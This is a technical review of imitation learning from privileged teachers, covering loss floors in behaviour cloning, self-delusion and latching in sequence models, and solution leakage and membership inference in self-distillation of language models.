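Behaviour cloning reached the right corner about as often as a single random guess among the four would. The task isn't hard without the information, since visiting all four corners takes 28 moves and an episode allows 60. Reinforcement learning found a policy that always succeeds, but behaviour cloning did not, even though it copied a perfect teacher.

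The last row of the table is a control that gives the learner the teacher's observation. In Corners, this observation differs from the learner's only in naming the target, and providing it raised cloning from 0.24 to 1.00, so the missing information caused the failure. The CollectHealth control is harder to interpret because it also replaced camera images with exact coordinates, which are easier to learn from. Averaging also doesn't fully explain the cloned policy's failure in CollectHealth. DAgger, which trains on situations the learner has reached, recovered most of the loss and beat reinforcement learning, so much of the failure must have come from the cloned policy's own accumulating errors.

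### A floor under the training loss

The averaging result also determines how low the loss can go. For a given observation, the logarithm in the KL divergence between expert and learner splits in two:

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid o,r)}{\pi(a\mid o)}=\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid o,r)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}+\log\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

Now average both sides over the hidden information and the expert's actions. The last term does not contain $r$, so averaging over $r$ replaces the expert's probabilities with $\bar\pi$ and gives the divergence between $\bar\pi$ and the learner. The middle term does not contain the learner's policy at all. Its average is the mutual information between the expert's action and the hidden information. The result is

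$$\mathbb{E}_r\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)+I(A;R\mid o)$$

Training can reduce the first term on the right to zero but cannot reduce the second. Yang and colleagues' formula for self-distillation is the special case where $r$ is the worked solution.

If the expert always takes the same action for a given $r$, the floor is the uncertainty about that action for someone who sees only $o$. With $n$ equally likely actions, it is $\ln n$. The room with three risky doors has a floor of $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). With four equally likely doors, or five doors in all, the floor is $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats. A learner whose loss has stopped at 1.39 on that decision has learned all it can about the choice from the demonstrations.

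The floor is easy to miss when it is averaged over a long task. If a demonstration contains one such choice and 99 moves that the learner can predict perfectly, the floor is only 0.014 nats per action, even though the whole outcome may depend on that choice.

Yang and colleagues saw a plateau of this kind in a language model. When a separate teacher without hidden information supervised the model, the divergence between the two fell steadily. When the teacher was a copy of the model with the worked solution in its prompt, the divergence dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its initial level. The two runs differed in the teacher as well as in the information, so the plateau is consistent with the floor but doesn't measure it. (The same runs produced the appeals to an absent "reference solution".)

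According to Mammadov and colleagues, the condition for there being no floor is that any extra information the teacher has makes no difference to its action once we know what the learner observes. The learner may also be able to reconstruct the hidden state from what it has seen so far. Cai and colleagues proved that copying an informed expert is efficient when the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the current state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) treats approximate decodability, meaning that the learner can nearly work out the hidden state, as the condition under which such copying may reasonably succeed.

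The floor in the loss does not determine how much reward the copy loses. If the expert chooses between two equally good routes by tossing a hidden coin, the floor is $\ln 2$, but the copy loses no reward by choosing at random. In the door example, raising the penalty from 2 to 200 would leave the floor at 1.10 nats but lower the copy's expected return to about −133.

Cai and colleagues show that, in general, a different loss function or way of collecting data can't avoid the problem. They construct one-step problems with two states, two observations and two actions, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ measures how well the observations distinguish the states, with 1 meaning perfectly, then even with infinite data the copy can fall short of the best uninformed policy by an amount arbitrarily close to $(1-\gamma)/4$. This holds however the trainer collects the data, and for all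 f-divergences, a broad family of mismatch measures that includes KL divergence.

### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Feng and colleagues constructed a case in which a teacher that always succeeds doesn't move the learner at all.

The task is to write a string of $T$ zeros and ones, and a checker accepts the string only if all the digits are the same. The student starts by choosing each digit with a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or one time in 512 for ten digits. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and recommends the attempt's last digit at every position. A teacher that writes its own string by this rule produces all zeros or all ones, so it always passes.

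As in self-distillation, training compares the student with the teacher at each position of the student's attempt. Suppose $T=4$ and the student has written 01. The teacher recommends 0 here if the finished attempt will end in 0, and 1 if it will end in 1. But the student hasn't generated its last digit yet, and the digits so far don't predict it. Averaged over both endings, the teacher recommends each digit half the time, which matches what the student already does. The same holds at every position. The divergence is $\ln 2$ per digit, and training can't lower this floor, so even perfect training leaves the student unchanged.

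The example works because the hidden digit contains no information about the task. All zeros and all ones are equally good answers, and the teacher needs the hidden digit only to choose the same digit at every position. Averaging each position separately destroys that coordination. The student could pass every time without the hidden digit by repeating its own previous digit.

It also matters that the student wrote the strings, because on-policy training here removes the pattern it could have copied. If the student trained on the teacher's strings instead, every example would be a single repeated digit. The student would learn to choose the first digit at random and then repeat it, and it would always pass.

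Feng and colleagues also proved that if the teacher's recommendations raise the student's chance of success on average over the hidden information, the averaged policy keeps exactly that average rise. Here, the chance of success assumes that the student writes the recommended token and then continues alone. In the digit task with $T=3$, after the student has written 00, a recommendation of 0 leads to certain success and a recommendation of 1 to certain failure. Each comes up half the time, so on average the recommendations don't raise the student's chance of success.

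Real teachers usually have a worked solution, which contains information about the task, so their advice should cancel less completely. But giving the teacher more information may not help the student much. Feng and colleagues tested this with a small language model whose teacher could already read the solution. When they changed only one thing, letting the teacher also read the student's whole attempt, the student's average score on three mathematics contests rose from 42.8 to 43.4, which is probably too small a change to tell from chance. As *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) puts it, "A good privileged solver can be a bad teacher," meaning that a model can solve problems well while it can read the extra information, yet its student can still do poorly afterwards on the question alone.

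### How large is the informed teacher's advantage in language models?

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much having the solution helps a model. They took attempts at mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and cut each off at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. The model then continued from each cut four times, with or without extra material in its prompt. They repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

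| Added to the prompt | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Worked solution (the informed teacher) | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| Empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% | 94% |

On failed attempts, giving the smaller model the solution raised its recovery rate from 37% to 77%. The teacher's prompt also differs from the student's in other ways, including a setting that turns on the model's longer "thinking" mode, so two controls kept that prompt but changed the solution. With a blank in place of the solution, the model recovered 37% of the time, the same as the student, and with an unrelated solution it did slightly worse. The 40-point advantage therefore comes from what the solution contains. Part of it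 comes from the final answer, but a solution with the answer removed also helped.

For the larger model, the advantage over the student is only 17 points. But the empty prompt did worse than no addition at all, so the content of the solution added 26 points relative to that control. The advantage shrinks with model size, though less than the comparison with the student suggests. The two columns also cover different problems, because each model continued its own failures.

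"Failed" attempts here include those that reached the 1,024-token training limit without an answer. About 72% of the smaller model's attempts failed, and 62% of all its attempts failed this way. Most of the failures were therefore unfinished attempts, and in many of its recoveries the student may have finished a sound attempt rather than corrected a mistake.

A student can in principle work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out which door is good. Part of the 40-point advantage therefore comes from the limits of this model, and a better model could remove that part. The averaging result applies to whatever the student still can't work out.

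The result also implies that a student of informed teachers should become less certain during training, because an average of several policies is at least as uncertain as those policies are on average. The smaller model's uncertainty about its next token did rise during self-distillation, from 0.40 to 0.70. But averaging may not be the only reason for the rise. The standard training code caps how much each possible token can add to the loss, and on failed attempts the cap removed 94% of the positive part of the divergence. Hossain and colleagues show that the cap can also reverse the direction in which training pushes a token's score.

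## Why does an imitator treat its own guesses as evidence?

The averaging result describes what a learner does when it cannot tell what the expert knew. Over a longer task, though, a learner with memory may work out some of the missing information. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down, even where the ice isn't visible. A self-driving car trained on their driving has no forecast, but in the recordings, a car that has been going fast usually has a driver who doesn't expect ice. A network with memory will learn this pattern because it helps to predict the driver's next action.

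When the network drives, the same rule treats the car's high speed as evidence that there is no ice. But the network set that speed without access to the forecast, so the speed is not evidence about the road.

### A fork with two answers

Suppose a traveller must choose left or right in every round. One direction is correct for the whole episode, with equal odds of being left or right. After each choice, a signal indicates the correct direction with 80% accuracy. The expert knows the correct direction and always takes it. The learner sees only the choices and the signals.

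The learner has nothing to go on at first, so it in effect tosses a coin, and goes left. The signal then says "right". Bayes' rule gives two different answers for the hidden context $c$, depending on who chose the action $a$ that came before the signal $o$:

$$P(c\mid a,o)\propto P(c)\,P(a\mid c)\,P(o\mid c,a)$$

$$P(c\mid do(a),o)\propto P(c)\,P(o\mid c,a)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The first formula is correct if an expert chose the action. An expert goes left with probability 1 if left is correct and 0 if right is correct, so "right" scores $0.5\times 0\times 0.8=0$ and "left" scores $0.5\times 1\times 0.2=0.1$. After scaling, left is certain to be correct, whatever the signal is. The second formula omits $P(a\mid c)$ because it assumes a coin flip chose the action, and a coin lands on left equally often in both contexts. It gives 0.4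 to right and 0.1 to left, so right is 80% likely to be correct.

| Events so far | Belief in "right" if the move counts as an expert's | Belief in "right" if the move counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Learner goes left | 0% | 50% |
| Signal says "right" | 0% | 80% |
| Learner goes left again, signal says "right" again | 0% | 94% |

Behaviour cloning learns the middle column. In 1,000 demonstrations, the expert starts by going left in about 500. The signal wrongly indicates "right" in about 100 of those, and the expert goes left again every time. So the learner has seen contrary signals after a left turn in training, and "left" was always the correct prediction. The offline loss can reach zero on every choice after the first, which is unpredictable without the context. When the learner acts, it makes its first choice at random and repeats it for the whole episode,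 so it is wrong throughout half of all episodes.

### Conditioning and intervening

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake a self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained to imitate an expert who knows where the prize is, but the model has to open a box without knowing. Whichever box it picks, it then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

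Their remedy is to condition on what the environment supplied and intervene on what the model chose. Conditioning on an action treats it as evidence of what the person who chose it knew. Intervening on an action, the "do" in the brake light example, removes the influence of its usual causes but keeps its effects. After going left, the learner can still learn from what happens next, but not from the fact that it went left. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as the distinction between seeing and doing.

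The rule depends on the causal order. If somebody placed the prize after seeing which box the model chose, the choice really would determine where the prize was, and the intervention formula would give that answer too.

Ortega and colleagues also worked out both policies for a five-armed bandit, a game where the player chooses one of five levers ("arms") each round. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm but chooses it only 60% of the time. They printed three runs of twenty rounds for each policy. In one run, the conditioning policy chose the same wrong arm 19 times, although it paid out only five times. In another, it settled on the best arm, which sometimes happens by luck. In all three of its runs, the intervening policy chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

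Those policies came from exact calculation, and a trained network might have behaved differently. Vuorio and colleagues therefore trained a network with memory on the same bandit, using unlimited fresh demonstrations to rule out overfitting. The network closely matched the calculated conditioning policy, both on the expert's histories and when it chose its own actions. In the second case, it did much worse than the expert.

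### Latching

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) use the term "latching" for a policy's repetition of its own past actions. They attribute it to using the wrong formula to infer the hidden context. The copycat problem has the same symptom, but latching comes from a false inference about what the expert knew.

One experiment with a five-armed bandit varied how often the expert chose a wrong arm and how often the feedback was false. After 2,000 rounds, the intervening policy matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The conditioning policy matched the expert at some combinations of error rates and failed at others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it could repeat its first random choice indefinitely, which would be right in only one episode in five. Both policies were Bayesian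 calculations, like those in the printed runs, so the boundaries come from the two formulas rather than from any network's training.

The fork shows how such a boundary arises. Suppose the expert takes the correct way only 90% of the time. The conditioning policy then treats its own left turn as nine-to-one evidence for left and a "right" signal as four-to-one evidence against it, so it still gives left a 69% chance. With an expert who is correct 70% of the time, the same history would give left only a 37% chance. Over many rounds, a policy that has settled on the wrong way stays there if the expert is more accurate than the signal, and eventually leaves it if the expert is less accurate. An expert who makes more mistakes is therefore safer to clone. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit, the conditioning policy likewise succeeded over a wider range of feedback as the expert's error rate rose.

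### Why training on its own moves helps

Suppose the learner makes the first move in 1,000 episodes of the fork, and the expert is asked after each signal which way to go. The learner goes left in about 500 episodes, and in about 250 of those the signal points right. Right is the correct way in about 200 of those 250, so the expert answers "right" in 80% of them. Ordinary supervised learning on these answers produces the intervention formula, even though the network is given no information about causes.

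DAgger collects data of this kind. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the learner's own action goes into the history, but the loss depends on the action the expert would have taken. DAgger is usually used because the learner's errors carry it into unfamiliar states, and they point out that this problem matters less as the learner's predictions improve. But the bias from a hidden context remains however large the network and dataset are. Removing it this way requires someone who knows the context to be available during training to supply the expert's actions.

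Swamy and colleagues proved a long-run version for cases where the history eventually reveals the context. For on-policy learners, the average shortfall per step is at most the error that remains in the long run, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode. To show that this weaker bound can be accurate, they describe a learner that walks beside a cliff and falls off with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Its mistakes become rarer, but the sum of their probabilities, $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$, grows without limit, and one fall ends all reward. The example has no hidden context, so it shows that early errors can be permanent, but not how often latching makes them so.

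Two experiments used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. In the first, the expert knew the target speed and the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its reward, while DAgger's reward did not drop sharply. In the second, a four-legged robot saw the target speed only after 200 steps. Every method's error fell at that point, most of all for the on-policy methods, and history again made the cloned policy worse.

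This fits the theory, but DAgger also teaches a robot to recover from unfamiliar positions, which could explain part of its advantage. Vuorio and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of better inference from that of recovery training. They trained one network to infer the hidden context from how the environment responded to the learner's own exploration, then cloned the demonstrations using those inferences, with no expert advice about new states. On three control tasks, this method clearly beat ordinary cloning, and it matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. Bad inference therefore probably caused much of ordinary cloning's shortfall. However, they had deliberately made the environments noisy so that the expert's actions were the better clue to the context, and the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

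In theory, a learner can also avoid the problem without expert advice, by practising until its overall behaviour resembles the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues tried a well-known method of this kind, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which beat ordinary cloning on one control task but did worse on the other two.

### When the history is enough

A clear signal before the first move would remove the problem at the fork, because the learner would know the context before it made any choices it could misread as evidence. More generally, the two formulas nearly agree when the environment reveals much more about the context than the expert's actions do. They differ most when a consistent expert acts in a noisy environment.

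The hidden fact also has to persist, and Swamy and colleagues assume that it stays fixed for the episode. If it changes at every step and leaves no trace, history doesn't help. The learner must also take actions that reveal the fact. In the dark grid described earlier, the expert had a map and never used the light switch, so even a learner that didn't treat its own actions as evidence would have had little reason to press it. Vuorio and colleagues concede that the intervening policy may not be the fastest way to find the hidden context, and that finding it can require deliberate exploration.

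These papers differ in emphasis on whether demonstrations alone can ever suffice. Swamy and colleagues describe interaction with the environment as necessary, and Ortega and colleagues explain why. If the learner's first move differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the learner's move may come from a different context. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations can suffice if there are infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and trying every action in every state repeatedly. One can then estimate the environment's responses separately from the expert's habits, but an expert who always takes the correct way never supplies such data.

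History can mislead for another reason. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers airline prices that combine a margin chosen by an expert with fluctuating costs the expert couldn't see. A cloned policy copies the effect of the costs as if it were part of the expert's judgement. The paper's method separates the two by using only older history, assuming that the disturbance from costs fades within a known number of steps. The policy it aims for still treats past actions as an expert's, so the correction would not by itself prevent latching.

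### Tests in language models

In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but the model receives both as one text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its own claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer says the menu has tacos instead. Most people who write that something is on a menu have seen the menu, so a model trained on human text learns to treat the claim as good evidence, even when the claim was its own guess.

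*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests fairly directly whether models treat their own guesses as evidence. It reports how often models changed their answer to a question after receiving advice. They changed it 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% of the time when they couldn't. The first answer came from the same question, so seeing it gave the models no new facts.

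The situation is closer to the fork when a user reveals a problem piece by piece, because the model may guess the missing parts and later messages can contradict the guess. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that accuracy on mathematics problems presented this way fell when the model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation. Leaving them out recovered much of the loss, according to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026). In ordinary conversations, however, replacing all earlier replies with a placeholder slightly lowered the quality of the next reply. Users often ask about something in an earlier reply.

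In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a supplied dictionary and keep a running total, then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether their training or the removal of that text protected them.

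This test shows that a model's apparent past behaviour changes what it does next. But the prompt contained everything needed for the task, so the model had no hidden fact about the task to infer. Earlier errors may instead suggest that the writer is careless, and a model that predicts likely text would then make more errors.

Agents that act over many turns show a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 54.4 across eight environments with its full history and 68.9 when they periodically cleared all but the latest round. The gain is surprising if feedback is useful, because clearing the history removes the environment's feedback along with the agent's actions. But it could come from shorter inputs in general. The model also attended more to matching positions in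 its earlier replies as the history grew, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove that copying caused the failures.

Repetition can also have causes other than a false inference about an expert. In ten-armed bandits, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that a small model, Gemma2 2B, grew more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the history, even when its rewards were low. The 27B version mostly avoided this but settled too early on the action with the best rewards so far. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models stopped exploring too early both after imitating expert bandit players and after reinforcement learning. One of the experts was a standard algorithm that has to discover the best arm from its own results, so it had no privileged information for the model to make false inferences about.

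*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of teacher on tasks with hidden variables. Models trained on the true answers, which come from an informed teacher, formed worse beliefs and used them less well than models trained on the outputs of an ideal reasoner that had only the available evidence. A direct test of self-delusion would also have to vary whether the model or an informed expert made the earlier choices, while keeping the text of the history the same.

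## Do language models appeal to solutions they cannot see?

Yang and colleagues, who published the output about an absent "reference solution", found that such outputs became more frequent during training. They argue that the model's weights gradually store noise from individual solutions. A simpler possibility is that the model picked up a phrase from its teacher. The difference matters because stored noise could distort reasoning that never mentions a solution, while a phrase should be easier to find and remove.

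### How self-distillation works

As in the report's opening example, the student first attempts a question unaided. The teacher, a copy of the same model that can also read a worked solution, then scores the attempt without writing any text of its own. At each position in the attempt, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program measures how far these probabilities diverge from the student's and averages the divergence over all positions. It then updates the student to match the teacher more closely. The teacher stays fixed during this update, but the training program may later refresh it from the updated student.

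The student can learn a word that it never wrote, because the comparison can cover every possible token. Suppose that after "Given that the", the teacher gives "reference" a 10% chance and the student gives it 0.1%. Let $P_T$ be the teacher's distribution and $P_S$ the student's. With the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)$, the upward push on the word's raw score is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.099. With the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)$, the push is scaled by the student's probability and is about 0.005 if both models give the remaining words the same relative probabilities.

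The choice of divergence should therefore affect how quickly the student picks up an unfamiliar phrase. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) derived their method for the reverse divergence but found that the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)$, worked best in practice.

### Leakage over 100 steps

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on worked solutions to reasoning problems that combine text and images. A much larger model in the same family generated the solutions, all of which reached the right answer.

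The number of leaking outputs rose throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. This doesn't show that leakage lowered accuracy, because both changed with the length of training. Yang and colleagues also don't say how they decided which outputs leaked. They may have counted only outputs that explicitly refer to a solution, or also those that assume one without mentioning it.

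They then tried two reduced versions of the comparison between teacher and student. Leakage rose in all three versions, but by different amounts.

| Version | What the student learns from | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top token | The teacher's most probable token, treated as certain | Most |
| Full comparison | The teacher's probability for every token | Middle |
| Student's top token | The teacher's probability for the token the student already favours | Least |

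### Noise that the weights might store

Their explanation starts from the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the weights. For a question whose solution is $r$, they split the gradient in two:

$$g(r)=g^{*}+\delta(r),\qquad \delta(r)=-\sum_v\big[P_T(v\mid r)-\bar P_T(v)\big]\,\nabla\log P_S(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over all tokens, and $\bar P_T$ is the teacher's distribution averaged over the solutions it might have seen. The first part, $g^{*}$, moves the student towards that average, which is the best copy of the teacher it can make. The second part, $\delta(r)$, depends on the particular solution, but it averages to zero over all possible solutions, so it doesn't change the average gradient.

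Real training never takes that average for a single question, because each question comes with one solution. Each update therefore includes some solution-specific noise, $\delta$, which Yang and colleagues argue need not cancel over a run. Early on, the student is far from the average teacher, so $g^{*}$ dominates and accuracy rises. As the student gets closer, $g^{*}$ shrinks but $\delta$ does not, because its size depends on how much the solutions change the teacher's predictions. From then on, they argue, the noise increasingly drives the updates, and the weights come to store links between questions and their solutions.

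They also describe a feedback loop. If the trainer keeps updating the teacher from the student, the stored links may make the teacher more sensitive to solutions, which would increase the noise. Freezing the teacher would stop the loop but would not remove the noise, and the student could then learn no more than the original teacher could teach it.

The account fits the timing of the accuracy peak, but it must also explain why the weights come to link questions to solutions, since noise that averages to zero could push them anywhere. Yang and colleagues answer that weights with this link lower the loss later in training, so training tends to keep them. This makes sense if the model is trained on the same questions repeatedly. In their main experiments, though, each step used 256 examples from a dataset of about 123,000, so 100 steps would cover about a fifth of it. If the leakage runs used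 the same settings, hardly any question appeared twice. The model could still have learned a link that also held for new questions, but much of that link would simply be the ability to solve them.

### A phrase that survives averaging

Some of what the teacher writes doesn't depend on what the solution says. Suppose a student answers "No" to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time and almost never writes the word "reference". The teacher gives a 90% chance to whichever answer its solution contains. At some earlier point in the attempt, it gives "reference" a 10% chance, whatever the solution says. Training with the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)$ pushes the student's probabilities for the two words as follows.

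| | Solution says "Yes" | Solution says "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the answer "No" | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Push on the word "reference" | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Training pushes the student's answer in different directions for different solutions, and these pushes cancel out. But it consistently pushes the student to use the word "reference" more, until the student uses it as often as the teacher does. A perfect copy of the average teacher would therefore use the word 10% of the time, even with no solution in its prompt.

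In Yang and colleagues' notation, $\delta$ is zero for this word, because the teacher gives it the same probability under every solution. The word also adds nothing to the mutual information that sets the lower bound on the loss. The most visible kind of leakage can therefore come entirely from $g^{*}$, the part of the gradient that they treat as beneficial. Elsewhere in the paper, they do note that a teacher that favours a wording such as "according to the hint" will push the student towards the same wording.

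The phrase can also explain the invented details in the published output. A model that has written "the reference solution says" has to finish the sentence, and the average teacher would finish it with something common in solutions to such questions, which could easily be "No" for a yes-or-no question. The model in the example then doubted its own calculation because it disagreed with the invented answer, so a borrowed phrase can harm a model's reasoning even if the weights contain no solution.

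Shenfeld and colleagues describe stray phrases of the same kind, such as "Based on the text...", in a method where only the teacher reads a demonstration. This phrase suits almost any text, so averaging should not remove it. This can happen even when the teacher reasons well. On a benchmark where a model must choose the right software tool, their base model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. They read 50 of the reasoning traces the model produced with a demonstration and found valid reasoning in every one.

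### Which observations would separate the two accounts?

The ranking of the three versions doesn't settle the question. Yang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the number of tokens through which solution-specific information enters the gradient. By that measure alone, the full comparison should leak most, but the teacher's top token leaks more. They explain this by adding that the top token delivers the information in the most concentrated form.

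A copied phrase could produce the same ranking. If "reference" is the teacher's most likely next word at some point, with a probability of 40%, training on only the teacher's most likely word raises that target to 100%. Training that adjusts only the student's most likely word can directly reinforce "reference" only once it is already that word. But training on only the teacher's most likely word would also remove the phrase from the target wherever it is second most likely, so copying doesn't guarantee the ranking either.

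Other observations would separate the accounts more clearly.

| Observation | If the weights store solutions | If the student copies a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what the model says about the unseen solution with the real one | It is right more often on questions from training than on similar new ones | It is right about as often on both |
| Call the solution something else in the teacher's prompt | Leakage changes little | The new name appears in the outputs |
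| Give the teacher several different solutions to each question | Leakage falls | Leakage stays about the same |
| Train for a long time with a frozen teacher | Leakage can keep rising | Leakage levels off near the teacher's own rate |

The last comparison requires knowing how often the teacher mentions the solution when it writes answers itself, which is easy to measure. If the student mentions solutions more often than the teacher does, copying alone can't explain the student's behavior.

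Existing papers provide a rough version of the renaming test. Students refer to a "reference solution" when the teacher's standard prompt introduces one by that name, and produce the stray phrase "Based on the text" when the teacher was given a text. Penaloza and colleagues gave their teacher hints and noticed that a few words referring to them, such as "hint", had unusually high divergence between teacher and student. The models and tasks differed between these papers, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the wording matches the kind of material the teacher saw, which favours the explanation that the explicit references are copied phrases.

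### What students keep from individual records

The weights may nevertheless store something about individual solutions. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker who has a question and its reference answer tries to tell whether a model trained on them. They trained fifteen student models on mathematics, medical questions or programming. In each case, only the teacher, a larger model, had access to the reference answers.

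The obvious test is to check whether the student assigns an unusually high probability to the reference answer. This barely worked. On one mathematics model, the test's AUROC was 0.516, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set.

Lu and colleagues therefore looked at what the student writes when shown both the question and the answer, sampling eight new attempts. They then removed the answer and compared the probability the student gave each token with the probabilities given by eight reference models that had similar training on other records. A token counted strongly as evidence when the student gave it a higher probability than all eight reference models did. Only about 7% of tokens in the mathematics test met this condition, but among those with the largest gaps,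 about 83% came from training records. Across the fifteen students, the mean AUROC was 0.875.

So a student can retain traces of individual records even though the reference answers never appeared in its training input. This supports part of Yang and colleagues' account. But all fifteen students improved on related benchmarks, so these traces can occur without a fall in accuracy. The training conditions here probably favoured memorisation more than Yang and colleagues' did. The mathematics students trained on only 512 problems, about eight times each.

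The traces may also come partly from the questions, because the student practised on them during training and the reference models did not. To isolate the effect of the answers, one could train two students on the same questions, give their teachers different valid solutions, and test whether an attacker can tell which solutions each teacher saw.

Most of these results are for larger teachers, but Lu and colleagues also tested self-distillation on one mathematics model. The attack was less effective than with the larger teacher at every point they checked, though it became more effective as training went on.

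One of their defences could help test the rival accounts of leakage. It trains only a small set of added weights, limits how much any one record can change them, and adds random noise. On the mathematics model, this lowered the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.490 and the gain on a mathematics contest from 5.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Such training suppresses what only one record contributes, but it can still pass on habits that thousands of records share. If students trained this way still wrote "the reference solution" as often as their teachers did, stored solutions would be an unlikely cause of the phrase.

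### A benchmark where leakage did not rise

Penaloza and colleagues measured leakage on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for an online shop. Their extra information came from a stronger model's successful attempts. It was either the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a hint in which the model being trained summarised the attempt. They marked an attempt as leaking if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "hint", "secret", "privileged" and "correct tool calls".

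During training, the share of marked attempts rose with all three kinds of hint. It was highest with tool names alone, lower when the arguments were included, and started lowest with written summaries. That tool names alone led to more leakage than the same names with arguments suggests that leakage doesn't depend only on how much information a hint contains. But the word list may suit some hints better than others, since "correct tool calls" describes a list of tools more naturally than it describes a written summary.

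The informed copy wrote these training attempts with the hint in its prompt, so when it mentioned a hint, it was referring to one that was there. The model's responses without a hint are the more relevant test, and Penaloza and colleagues found no meaningful increase in the listed words in those responses over 300 training steps of Qwen3-8B.

Several differences could explain why Yang and colleagues saw leakage rise and Penaloza and colleagues did not:

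- Yang and colleagues' student learned only to match its teacher. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded success at the task, so the updates did not depend on imitation alone.
- Penaloza and colleagues' method can penalise the informed copy for writing things that the uninformed copy would find unlikely. The word "hint" is a good example, so this penalty could weaken the habit in the teacher before the student learns it.
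- Their final experiments also penalised the listed words directly. In a separate comparison, this penalty lowered leakage during training only a little and did not noticeably change task performance.
- That comparison updated only the informed copy directly, and the uninformed copy changed because the two share weights. If the test without hints used the same setup, the student never trained directly to imitate its teacher's wording.

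The two groups may also have counted different things. The published excerpt about the "reference solution" contains none of the words on Penaloza and colleagues' list, so their detector would have missed it, as it would miss "Based on the text". The detector would also wrongly count an agent as leaking if it offered a customer a helpful hint.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, use "leakage rate" for something else again. At each position, they take the change in the log-probability of every token when the model can see a solution, square the changes and add them up:

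$$\|\Delta_t\|^2=\sum_v\big[\log P_T(v)-\log P_S(v)\big]^2$$

This measures how strongly the solution affects the teacher, regardless of whether it improves the reasoning or only adds a phrase. The measure can even fall as leakage in the ordinary sense gets worse, because when the student starts to write "reference" as often as the teacher, the gap for that word disappears and no longer adds to the total.

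Li and colleagues prove that their method lowers the effective rate, but this follows largely from the method's design, which gives the teacher less weight where the two distributions disagree. With their settings, the reduction can't exceed about 28%. Their evidence about behaviour is accuracy on unfamiliar questions. During ordinary self-distillation, accuracy on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions fell from 40.5% to 28.6%. Leakage could have caused this, but so could overfitting to the multiple-choice questions used in training.

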